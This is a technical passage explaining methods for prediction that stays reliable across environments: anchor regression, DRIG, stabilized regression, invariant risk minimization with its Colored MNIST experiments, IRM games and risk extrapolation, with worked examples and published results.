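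Least squares is the case $\gamma = 1$, so it already protects against shifts of about the size seen in training. No value of $\gamma$ protects against a shift in a new direction, as when a new hospital differs from the training hospitals in a way that they don't differ from each other.

The computation needs only ordinary least squares on altered data. With $\Pi_A$ as the version of $P_A$ for a finite sample, the altered inputs and outcomes are

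$$\tilde{X} = (\mathrm{Id} - \Pi_A)X + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\Pi_A X, \qquad \tilde{Y} = (\mathrm{Id} - \Pi_A)Y + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\Pi_A Y$$

When the anchor is the hospital and $\gamma = 25$, the transformation moves each hospital's averages five times as far from the overall average but does not change the differences between patients in the same hospital. The regression is then fit to data in which the hospitals differ more than they really do. If there are more features than observations, one can add a lasso penalty. However, the usual confidence intervals from a regression on the transformed data are not valid.

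### Anchors that are not instruments

The theorem still holds if $A$ affects the outcome directly, but the limit $\gamma \to \infty$ then no longer gives the causal effect. If the outcome in the example is instead $Y := X + A + H + \varepsilon_Y$, the coefficient tends to 2 as $\gamma$ grows, although the effect of $X$ is still 1. The coefficient 2 predicts better when the variance of $A$ rises to 25. Its error is 2, while the true effect gives an error of 27 because it ignores the direct influence of $A$ on $Y$, which is correlated with $X$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the anchor shifts the hidden confounder, and the true effect predicts worse than least squares at every size of shift.

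Even valid instruments may be too few to identify the causal coefficients. When the anchor only records the environment, there is only one average residual per environment to equalize. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, point out that instrumental variables regression then needs more environments than features. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which anchor regression with an environment indicator does not approach the causal coefficients as $\gamma \to \infty$.

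Comparing the coefficients at the two ends of the range gives a partial check. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma \to \infty$ yield the same coefficients, every value in between does too. Under some further assumptions, these coefficients are causal effects free of confounding. In the worked example, the coefficients at the two ends are 1.5 and 1, and the difference correctly indicates a problem.

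They applied a weaker form of this check to gene activity in 13 human tissues, with measured and estimated sources of variation as anchors. They ranked each association by its smallest absolute coefficient across values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The top associations in one tissue reappeared at the top in another more often than with the ordinary lasso. A lasso model explained an average of 37% of the variance in new samples from the same tissue, but did slightly worse than a constant prediction in a different tissue.

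### When only the variances change

Anchor regression with an environment indicator uses only differences in averages between environments. In the three-variable example with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, every variable has mean zero in both environments, so the penalty is zero for every linear predictor. Anchor regression therefore gives the least-squares answer for any $\gamma$.

Shen and colleagues address this with a method called DRIG, short for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It compares whole risks instead of average residuals:

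$$\min_b \; R^{\min}(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega^e \left( R^e(b) - R^{\min}(b) \right), \qquad R^{\min}(b) = \min_e R^e(b)$$

The weights $\omega^e$ add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0$, DRIG uses only the environment with the lowest risk, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is least squares on the pooled data. Values of $\gamma$ above 1 exaggerate the differences between environments. If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG is the same as anchor regression. The theory assumes a reference environment in which all the disturbances are at their smallest, though Shen and colleagues also give a relaxed version of this condition.

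In the two-feature example from the yeast section, the variance of $X_1$ and the noise variance of its effect $X_2$ both rise from 1 to 4. With the environments weighted equally, DRIG puts a weight of $1/(2 + 1.5\gamma)$ on $X_2$ and the rest on $X_1$, which is the best predictor for an environment where both variances are $1 + 1.5\gamma$. Anchor regression keeps the weight on $X_2$ at 0.29 for every $\gamma$, while DRIG lowers it from 0.29 at $\gamma = 1$ to 0.06 at $\gamma = 10$ and in the limit uses only the cause, $X_1$.

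In the three-variable example, DRIG moves the other way. The same calculation gives the best predictor for $s = 10 + 5\gamma$, whose weight on the effect $X_2$ tends to 1 as $\gamma$ grows. DRIG protects only against larger versions of the changes that occurred in training, and those changes make $X_2$ relatively more informative because the noise in $X_2$ has the same variance in both environments.

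### Choosing γ

In theory, $\gamma$ should be the square of the ratio between the largest expected shift and the typical shift in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also show, without assuming a causal model, that if all variables are Gaussian and there is one continuous anchor, the objective is a quantile of the mean squared error across the anchor's values. Minimizing the 90th percentile takes $\gamma \approx 2.7$, and the 95th takes $\gamma \approx 3.8$. They recommend cross-validation that holds out whole groups, such as entire days or hospitals, because real data are rarely Gaussian.

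They tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., which they predicted from temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the day as the anchor. On held-out days, $\gamma \approx 2$ gave the lowest 90th percentile of the daily error, about 10% below that of least squares. For the 5th percentile, which describes the easiest days, the best $\gamma$ was about 0.35. The 10% gain is probably a little optimistic, because they chose $\gamma$ and measured the gain on the same held-out data.

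Cross-validation works only if future shifts resemble the differences between the training groups. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) simulated random linear systems in which the possible shifts were ten times as large in the test environments as in the training environments. In the 458 of 1,000 systems where some useful features were unstable, anchor regression did not generalize, because cross-validation had tuned it to the smaller training shifts. Their method, stabilized regression, had lower errors in these systems than both anchor regression and instrumental variables regression.

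### Averaging the stable subsets

Stabilized regression returns to subsets of features, but its aim is prediction. It has four steps:

1. Fit a regression for each subset of the features.
2. Give the subset a stability score, such as the p-value of a test that the regression is the same in every environment.
3. Give it a prediction score, such as the negative mean squared error.
4. Discard the subsets that fail the stability test, keep those whose accuracy is close to the best of the rest, and average their predictions.

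ICP reports only the features that all accepted subsets share. Averaging instead spreads the risk of mistakes in the tests over many subsets, which Pfister and colleagues credit for the lower errors in their simulations. The search still takes a lot of computation, so with more than about 15 features, they first screen out those with little predictive value and then sample subsets at random.

Keeping features that are not causes can reduce prediction error. For example, let $Y := X_1$ plus noise, and let $X_2$ and $X_3$ each be $Y$ plus noise, where $X_1$ and all the noise terms have variance 1. The environments shift only $X_2$. The empty subset, $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_3\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ are all stable, so ICP returns no features. With enough data, stabilized regression settles on $\{X_1, X_3\}$, whose squared error of 0.5 is half that of $X_1$ alone.

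A regression on all three features, fitted in one environment, has an even lower error, 0.33, as long as $X_2$ does not shift. If $X_2$ shifts by $t$, the error rises by $t^2/9$, so it exceeds 0.5 when the shift is larger than about 1.2.

Pfister and colleagues call the set $\{X_1, X_3\}$ in such a system the stable blanket of $Y$, after the Markov blanket, which is the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about $Y$. In a causal graph without hidden confounders, the Markov blanket consists of the direct causes of $Y$, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The stable blanket excludes every direct effect of $Y$ that an intervention targets, along with everything downstream of that effect. It is the smallest set of the remaining features that makes the other remaining features uninformative about $Y$.

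The stable blanket always contains the direct causes and lies inside the Markov blanket. It equals the Markov blanket when there are no interventions, and it shrinks to the direct causes when there are interventions on every variable except $Y$. Pfister and colleagues prove that a regression on the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error among regressions on subsets that stay valid in new environments. This result assumes that nobody intervenes on $Y$ and that new interventions affect the same variables as before. The predictor in the example fails if a new environment shifts $X_3$.

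An application to gene function in mice motivated the method. Researchers had fed mice from 57 inbred strains either a low-fat or a high-fat diet and measured protein levels in their livers. The data covered 3,939 genes in 315 samples. Pfister and colleagues used diet as the environment and the protein level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol, as the outcome. They ran the method with and without the stability requirement to separate genes with a stable relation to Hmgcs1 from genes whose relation depends on diet. Many of the genes that the method selected with high confidence belong to the known cholesterol pathway or to a neighbouring one.

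They then took seven known pathways, used each gene in turn as the outcome, and checked how many other genes from its pathway ranked near the top. Stabilized regression mostly did at least as well as the alternatives, and its advantage was clearest for RNA measurements from the ribosome pathway. On protein data, simple correlation also often did very well. Pathway membership is only a rough guide to which genes work together. The comparison also does not test whether the labels "stable" and "unstable" are right or whether the predictions would hold under a third diet.

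### Nine intensive-care databases

Hospital data offer a more direct test, because one can train a model on some hospitals and use it to predict in another. Londschien, Burger and colleagues did this in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), using records of about 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted four outcomes: blood lactate level 4 hours ahead, creatinine level 24 hours ahead, circulatory failure within 8 hours and acute kidney injury within 48 hours.

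The anchor was the database. Six databases served for both training and testing, and each was held out in turn as the target while the models trained on the other five. Three more served only for testing because they looked very different from the start. One comes from a Chinese children's hospital, one covers Chinese patients with suspected infections, and one comes from a Chicago hospital network with sparser records.

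Besides the linear method, Londschien and colleagues tested a nonlinear version called anchor boosting. It adds up 1,000 small decision trees, each of which reduces the anchor objective a little further. For yes-or-no outcomes, the derivative of the log-likelihood replaces the residual. The robustness theorem does not extend to these trees. In practice, though, they avoid the extreme values that a linear model can produce outside the range of the training data, because their predictions stay constant there.

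For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the squared error by around 1% in four target databases and around 3% in the children's hospital, compared with the same method at $\gamma = 1$. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% in three targets. For kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy for rare events, rose by about 1% in some targets and 4% in the children's hospital. Results for lactate and circulatory failure improved in only some of the targets.

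These gains are for a well-chosen $\gamma$, which proved difficult to find without data from the target. Cross-validation that left out one training database at a time usually picked a value between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider this reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three unusual ones. Setting $\gamma$ from the expected size of the shifts doesn't work well either, because the best value depends on the ordinary regularization. When they made this regularization ten times stronger in the linear model, the best $\gamma$ became about ten times smaller.

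The data also violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes the same noise everywhere, but some hospitals are harder to predict than others, and these differences in error are much larger than any gain from the anchor. It also assumes that the anchor is an outside influence, which a patient's diagnosis codes can't be because staff usually assign them at the end of a stay. The linear method still helped predict lactate in some targets with these codes as the anchor. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates violations of its assumptions, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the mechanism in the theorem and how much from extra regularization.

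To judge whether a 1% gain matters, they estimated how many patients from the target hospital a model trained only on local data would need to match the imported one. In several databases, including an older one from Boston, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the model without the anchor penalty. Matching the imported creatinine models took the fewest local patients at the children's hospital, where the percentage gain was largest. Fewer than 100 were enough there, with or without the penalty.

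Londschien and colleagues also measured when data from other hospitals stop being useful, though they did not measure the anchor penalty's contribution separately. With very few local patients, the imported model works best unchanged. With more, it is better to keep the structure of the imported trees and adjust their predictions to the local data. Eventually a model trained only on local patients is at least as good. For five of the six main databases, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once there were 10,000 to 50,000 local patients.

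## Colored digits: invariant risk minimization

Searching through subsets of features makes sense when each feature is a meaningful quantity, such as the activity of a gene, but a single pixel is not. If a handwritten seven moves two pixels to the left, it is still a seven, but different pixels light up. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation takes place between the real-world concepts that a camera captures, not between pixels, so a causal graph of the observed variables is an awkward assumption for images. The search would also be infeasible, since even a 14-by-14 image has 196 pixels, which form about $10^{59}$ subsets.

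IRM learns a representation instead of choosing a subset of the input variables. The representation is a function $\Phi$ that turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction. Choosing a subset is the special case in which $\Phi$ copies some inputs and drops the rest. A neural network can learn more general functions, such as one that responds to the shape of a digit wherever it appears in the image.

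### The two-level problem

A representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ if a single classifier $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every environment. With squared error or cross-entropy, the average outcome given the features determines the optimal classifier, so $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ must be the same in all environments for every value $h$ that occurs in all of them.

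IRM looks for the most accurate predictor of this kind:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \text{ in every training environment } e$$

Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictors, which rules out useless invariant ones such as a constant. The problem is hard to solve because each constraint is itself a minimization problem. Checking a single $\Phi$ means finding the best classifier in each environment, and these classifiers change whenever $\Phi$ does.

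### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty $\mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$ that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$. They add it to the risk with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

Suppose that $w$ is linear and the loss is squared error. If we write the features $\Phi(X^e)$ as a row vector, the best classifier in environment $e$ is the least-squares solution

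$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)^\top \Phi(X^e)\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)^\top Y^e\right]$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$, but it behaves badly. Take the three-variable example from the first section, where $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $s$ is 10 or 20. Let the features be $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and fix $w = (1, 0)$. The stable solution is $c = 0$, where the representation drops $X_2$. For any other $c$, the least-squares solution undoes the scaling by giving $cX_2$ the coefficient $s/((s+1)c)$, so the squared distance is

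$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

With $s = 10$, this is 0.83 at $c = 10$, 1.65 at $c = 1$ and 83 at $c = 0.1$, but it is zero at exactly $c = 0$. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the solution.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying through by the matrix removes it and leaves the normal equations, the conditions that define a least-squares solution. The penalty is then the amount by which $w$ violates them:

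$$\mathbb{D}_{lin}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)^\top \Phi(X^e)\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)^\top Y^e\right] \right\|^2$$

In the example, this equals $c^2 s^2$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c = 0$. In general, $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in environment $e$.

A network could make this penalty vanish by shrinking its features, without becoming any more invariant. For example, halving the features and doubling $w$ cuts $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ to a quarter but leaves every prediction unchanged. Fixing $w$ at some nonzero value and training only $\Phi$ solves this problem. In principle, this doesn't limit which predictors the network can learn, because a suitable change to $\Phi$ can make up for any invertible change to $w$.

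It may seem that the fixed $w$ should still be a vector with one weight per feature. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number is enough. Let $v$ be the coefficients of the whole predictor, so that it predicts $v^\top X$, and let the risks be convex and differentiable. Then $v$ is an invariant predictor for some linear representation if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e$$

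The left side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the coefficients grow in proportion. The condition therefore requires that multiplying the predictions by a constant would not lower the risk in any environment. If it holds, the prediction can serve as a one-dimensional representation, with $w = 1$ as the optimal classifier on top.

This version of the condition no longer depends on squared error. For any loss, one can multiply the output by a dummy number $w$, fix $w$ at 1, and measure how quickly the risk would change if $w$ moved. The result is IRMv1:

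$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire predictor. In his slides on the same work, *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, Bottou describes the multiplier as a frozen layer at the end of the network. The penalty favors networks for which unfreezing this layer would not improve performance in any environment.

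### Estimating the penalty from mini-batches

Neural networks train on small random batches of data, which creates a problem because the penalty is the square of an expected value. If $\hat{g}$ is the gradient estimated from one batch and $g$ is the true gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}^2] = g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{g})$$

Squaring the estimate therefore also penalizes noise. For example, if $g = 0$, the gradients of single examples have variance 1, and the batch has 100 examples, then the estimated penalty averages 0.01. Multiplying it by a $\lambda$ of 10,000 gives 100.

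Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying their gradients. The expected value of the product is exactly $g^2$, though a single product can be negative. Their code shuffles each environment's examples, then computes one gradient from the even positions and the other from the odd ones.

### Solving the three-variable example

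With squared error, the gradient with respect to the multiplier is $2(\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY])$ for a predictor $f$, so the penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ in every environment. For $f = aX_1 + bX_2$ in the three-variable example, this becomes

$$s\left(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\right) + b^2 = 0$$

In a single environment, the solutions form an ellipse that includes that environment's least-squares regression. But the equation has to hold for both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero, so $b^2$ must also be zero. With $b = 0$, the bracket reduces to $a^2 - a$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. The total risk across the two environments is 60 at $a = 0$ and 30 at $a = 1$, so IRM selects $\hat{Y} = X_1$. Neither ERM nor worst-case training found this predictor.

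That is the limit as $\lambda \to \infty$, and IRMv1 approaches it slowly. Near the solution, a small weight $b$ on $X_2$ lowers the risk in proportion to $b$, while the penalty grows only as $b^4$. Minimizing the IRMv1 objective numerically gives a weight on $X_2$ of about 0.23 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and about 0.10 at $\lambda = 16{,}000$. Even the predictor for $\lambda = 16{,}000$ would be off by about 100,000 after the intervention that sets $X_2$ to a million.

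Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on larger versions of this example, with ten causes and ten effects. In some versions a hidden confounder influenced all the variables, and in some they scrambled the features so that each observed input mixed causes and effects. They drew 1,000 samples from each of three training environments and used one environment to choose $\lambda$. IRM recovered the true coefficients more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions, and its error was usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP rejected most of the true causes, as expected from its cautious design.

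### The Colored MNIST test

To test the method on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset called Colored MNIST from the handwritten digits of MNIST. They made each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is 0–4 and 1 if it is 5–9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label $y$.
3. Flip $y$ with probability $p^e$ to get a color code, and color the digit red or green accordingly.

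The color therefore disagrees with the final label in a fraction $p^e$ of the images, which is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only color is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, because of the flipped labels. Color, the unstable feature, is thus the better predictor in both training environments, as $X_2$ was in the three-variable example.

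A simplified version shows how the penalty distinguishes the digit from the color. Suppose the final label $Y$, the digit's preliminary label $D$ and the color $C$ each take the values $\pm 1$, and the loss is squared error. The correlation between two such variables is one minus twice the rate at which they disagree, so $D$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $Y$ in both training environments, while $C$ has a correlation of 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. The best multiplier for a single $\pm 1$ feature is its correlation with $Y$. A multiplier of 0.5 is therefore optimal for $D$ in both environments, but no single multiplier is optimal for $C$ in both.

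Mixtures fail too. For $f = aD + bC$ and a color correlation of $\rho$, the condition $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ becomes

$$a^2 + b^2 - 0.5a + \rho \, b(a - 1) = 0$$

This holds at both $\rho = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.8$ only if $b = 0$ or $a = 1$. Setting $a = 1$ would require $b^2 = -0.5$, which is impossible, so the only nonzero solution is $f = 0.5D$. With fewer flipped labels, some mixtures of digit and color also satisfy the condition. ERM on the pooled data gives the digit a weight of 0.29 and the color a weight of 0.60, so its predictions always follow the color.

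The results with neural networks on the actual images are close to these calculations.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.6% | 14.6% |
| IRM | 70.9% | 66.1% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Ideal invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The grayscale model cannot use color, so it shows what a network can achieve from the shapes alone. IRM comes within 7 points of its accuracy on the test environment, even though nobody specified which feature IRM should ignore. But IRM's accuracy drops by almost 5 points between training and test, compared with less than 1 point for the grayscale model, which suggests that IRM still uses color a little.

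Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label is 1 at each level of the network's output. For an invariant predictor, the curves for the three environments would coincide. IRM's curves are closer together than ERM's but still differ at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect there are too few examples at these extremes to estimate the differences well.

### Choosing the penalty weight

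Arjovsky and colleagues give no rule for choosing $\lambda$ and the other hyperparameters on Colored MNIST. Bottou notes only that they set the weight high enough to bring the penalty close to zero. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) reran IRM with the original architecture and a penalty weight of 91,257, which they switched on after 190 of the 500 training steps. Such a specific number probably comes from an automated search, which needs a score to compare settings.

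Accuracy on the training environments cannot be that score, because a model that follows the color reaches 85% on validation data from those environments, while the ideal invariant predictor reaches only 75%. Holding out one training environment does not help either, because following the color is still right in at least 80% of cases there. Color becomes misleading only in the test environment, so picking settings by accuracy requires test data or another environment in which color is less reliable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original paper, returned to this problem in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), where they call model selection "non-trivial" when a model must predict well in environments it was not trained on.

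IRM's accuracy also depends heavily on the training settings. An independent reproduction published as code, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, came close to the original accuracy only after many hyperparameter trials, and training was often unstable depending on the random seed. In its most common failure, the penalty was too heavy and the network learned to give the same output for every image, which left it stuck at 50% accuracy. This can happen because multiplying an output of zero by any number changes nothing, so the penalty is zero. Switching the penalty on late presumably helps because the network has already learned some useful features by then. Even so, Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM's test accuracy over ten runs averaged 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

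### The linear theorem

Stability across the training environments is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in a linear setting. The outcome depends on hidden variables $Z_1$, and the observed inputs $X$ are a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$, but $Z_2^e$ can depend on both in any way, as it would if it were an effect of $Y$. $Z_1$ must be recoverable from $X$ by a linear function. Unlike the guarantee that ICP finds all the causes, the theorem does not require Gaussian data, particular kinds of intervention or even a causal graph.

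Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of $\Phi$, which is the number of independent features it keeps. The theorem requires more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they must differ enough from each other, a condition called linear general position. Then any predictor that $\Phi$ elicits as invariant in training is also invariant in all environments.

The proof is a counting argument. If the predictor is not the true one, each environment yields a vector of violations of the normal equations, and $\Phi$ must map all these vectors to zero for the predictor to be invariant across them. A representation of rank $r$ can map only $d - r$ independent directions to zero. General position means the vectors span more directions than that, so the false predictor fails the invariance condition in at least one environment.

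The theorem requires many environments. With 100 inputs, the number must exceed 199 if the representation keeps one feature and 52 if it keeps 50. Even in the three-variable example, which has only two inputs, the formula requires at least four environments at rank one, although two were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is pessimistic and note that two environments often suffice in their experiments. Later analyses of a Gaussian model give sharper bounds.

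*Invariant Risk Minimization* also proves that almost all possible sets of environments satisfy general position (the exceptions have measure zero). But real environments often differ in only a few respects, so they can still be among the exceptions. In the earlier case where only the variance of $X_1$ changes, general position fails however many environments there are, and IRM selects the regression on both $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$ because it has a lower risk.

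There is no such theorem for nonlinear models. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each environment's zero-gradient condition removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible representations, so that enough diverse environments would leave only the invariant predictor. They could not find a nonlinear version of general position that they could prove almost always holds. They also left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could have both low risk and a low penalty. Later work showed that this can happen even with two binary features.

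Bottou also cautions that Colored MNIST is hard for ERM because of its flipped labels, whereas in many real datasets the stable feature determines the label, as shape does in the cow example. People label the images by looking at them and try to be consistent. With enough data, pooled training then finds the stable rule by itself, at least for the kinds of images it has seen. On a page about the paper, Arjovsky and colleagues later wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", but that it was too early to give up.

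### A game between environments

Ahuja and colleagues solve the two-level problem without the gradient penalty, by turning it into a game. Each of the $m$ environments has its own classifier $w^e$, but all of them must predict with the average of the classifiers. The environments take turns, and each one adjusts its own classifier to lower its own risk while the others stay fixed:

$$w^e \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e\left(\frac{1}{m}\Big[\bar{w} + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\right)$$

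The game is at a Nash equilibrium when no environment can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. Suppose some environment would do better with another classifier $w'$ than with the average. It could then switch its own classifier to $m w' - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q$, making the average equal to $w'$, so the game was not at an equilibrium. The proof requires only that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. It therefore covers many nonlinear classifiers, whereas IRMv1 checks only whether a fixed multiplier is optimal.

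The theorem does not guarantee that the environments will reach an equilibrium by taking turns. In the simplified Colored MNIST problem with color as the only feature, the first environment's risk is lowest when the average coefficient is 0.6, and the second's when it is 0.8. Each round, the first environment lowers its coefficient by 0.4 and the second raises its own by the same amount, so the average alternates between 0.6 and 0.8 forever. With the digit as the only feature, both environments have their lowest risk at 0.5, and the game reaches equilibrium in the first round.

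Ahuja and colleagues saw similar oscillations with neural networks. On a colored version of Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the averaged classifier's training accuracy alternated between about 88%, when it relied heavily on color, and about 75%, when it hardly used color. After a minimum number of steps, they stopped each run when training accuracy fell below a threshold, which they chose by looking at the accuracy plot. The final model is therefore a point in a cycle rather than an equilibrium, and choosing this stopping rule requires knowing that the state with lower training accuracy is the better one.

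They compared IRM with two versions of the game, one that feeds the raw image to the classifiers and one that also learns a representation. All four datasets use the same flip rates as Colored MNIST. The last one uses the position of a small patch instead of color. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over ten runs.

| Dataset | IRM | Game, raw image | Game, learned representation |
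|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 |
| Colored circles and squares | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 |
| Fashion MNIST with patches | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |

The game's results vary much less between runs, perhaps partly because the stopping rule ends every run at a similar training accuracy. Its average is clearly higher than IRM's only on Colored Fashion MNIST. On the circles and squares, all three methods beat ERM's 10% accuracy but do no better than guessing, while a model trained on grayscale images reaches 67%.

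## Risk extrapolation and penalties on gradients

IRM requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, and neither the gradient penalty nor the game enforces this reliably. A simpler approach is to compare the average loss, or risk, in each environment. A predictor that relies on color has a lower risk where color is more reliable, so a gap between the training risks suggests a spurious feature. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) introduces risk extrapolation (REx), which penalizes this gap.

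### Negative weights on environments

Worst-case training minimizes the largest weighted average of the training risks, where the weights are at least zero and add up to one. The min-max form of REx also allows negative weights, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$. With $m$ environments, it minimizes

$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\; \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{\min}} \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_e R^e(f)$$

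Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ gives ordinary worst-case training. Lower values penalize differences between the risks more heavily, and in the limit $\lambda_{\min} \to -\infty$ the risks must be equal.

Negative weights describe environments outside the range of the training data. In Colored MNIST, color disagrees with the label in 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Weights of 8 and −7 give $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$. Since nothing else differs between the environments, the same weights turn the two training risks into the test risk. In the simplified version with squared error, a predictor that multiplies the color by 0.7 has training risks of 0.65 and 0.37, and its test risk is $8 \times 0.65 - 7 \times 0.37 = 2.61$. With $\lambda_{\min} = -7$, REx protects against the test environment without any data from it. Weights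 of 10 and −9 would describe an impossible environment where color disagrees with the label in 110% of the images, but the formula still includes it if $\lambda_{\min}$ is −9 or lower.

Krueger and colleagues found a second form, V-REx, simpler and more stable. It penalizes the variance of the risks:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R^e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\left(\{R^e(f)\}_e\right)$$

The original V-REx objective uses the sum of the risks instead of the average, which only rescales $\beta$. In the simplified example, the digit predictor has a risk of 0.75 in both environments. The color predictor has an average risk of 0.51 and a variance of 0.0196, so the digit predictor has the lower V-REx objective once $\beta$ exceeds $0.24 / 0.0196 \approx 12$. The best predictor at that $\beta$ still uses both features. The digit gets more weight than the color when $\beta$ is above about 15.6, and at $\beta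 = 1{,}000$ the weights are 0.50 on the digit and 0.02 on the color.

### Why equal risks should indicate causes

Under much the same assumptions as ICP, including constant noise in $Y$, the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment, because its errors come only from that noise.

For linear models, Krueger and colleagues prove that if the environments include three different interventions on each feature, only the causal predictor has equal risk in all of them. Suppose some coefficients are wrong, and let $X_j$ be the last feature in the causal order with a wrong coefficient, off by $\alpha$. Setting $X_j$ to $x$ contributes $\alpha x$ to the prediction error, which makes the risk a quadratic function of $x$. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so three different settings of $X_j$ cannot all give the same risk unless $\alpha = 0$. A second theorem drops linearity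 but requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the features, and no dataset contains all of those.

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that extrapolation alone justifies abandoning ERM. It studies a repeated game in which an adversary chooses combinations of environments, with bounded negative weights allowed, and a learner chooses a predictor each round. After $T$ rounds, the adversary can force any learner's excess loss over the best fixed predictor up to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, and ERM with suitable regularization achieves this rate. The game involves a long series of environments, while REx typically has two or three, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for REx in that setting.

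### Colored digits with shifted inputs

On the original Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept IRM's architecture and hyperparameters and replaced only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7 ± 0.9% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| Min-max REx | 72.4% | 66.1 ± 1.5% |
| Worst-case training | 88.9% | 22.3 ± 4.6% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |

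The first three are too close to rank, and Krueger and colleagues note that the settings for these three were tuned on the test environment. They base their claim of an advantage over IRM on variants in which the distribution of the inputs also changes, known as covariate shift.

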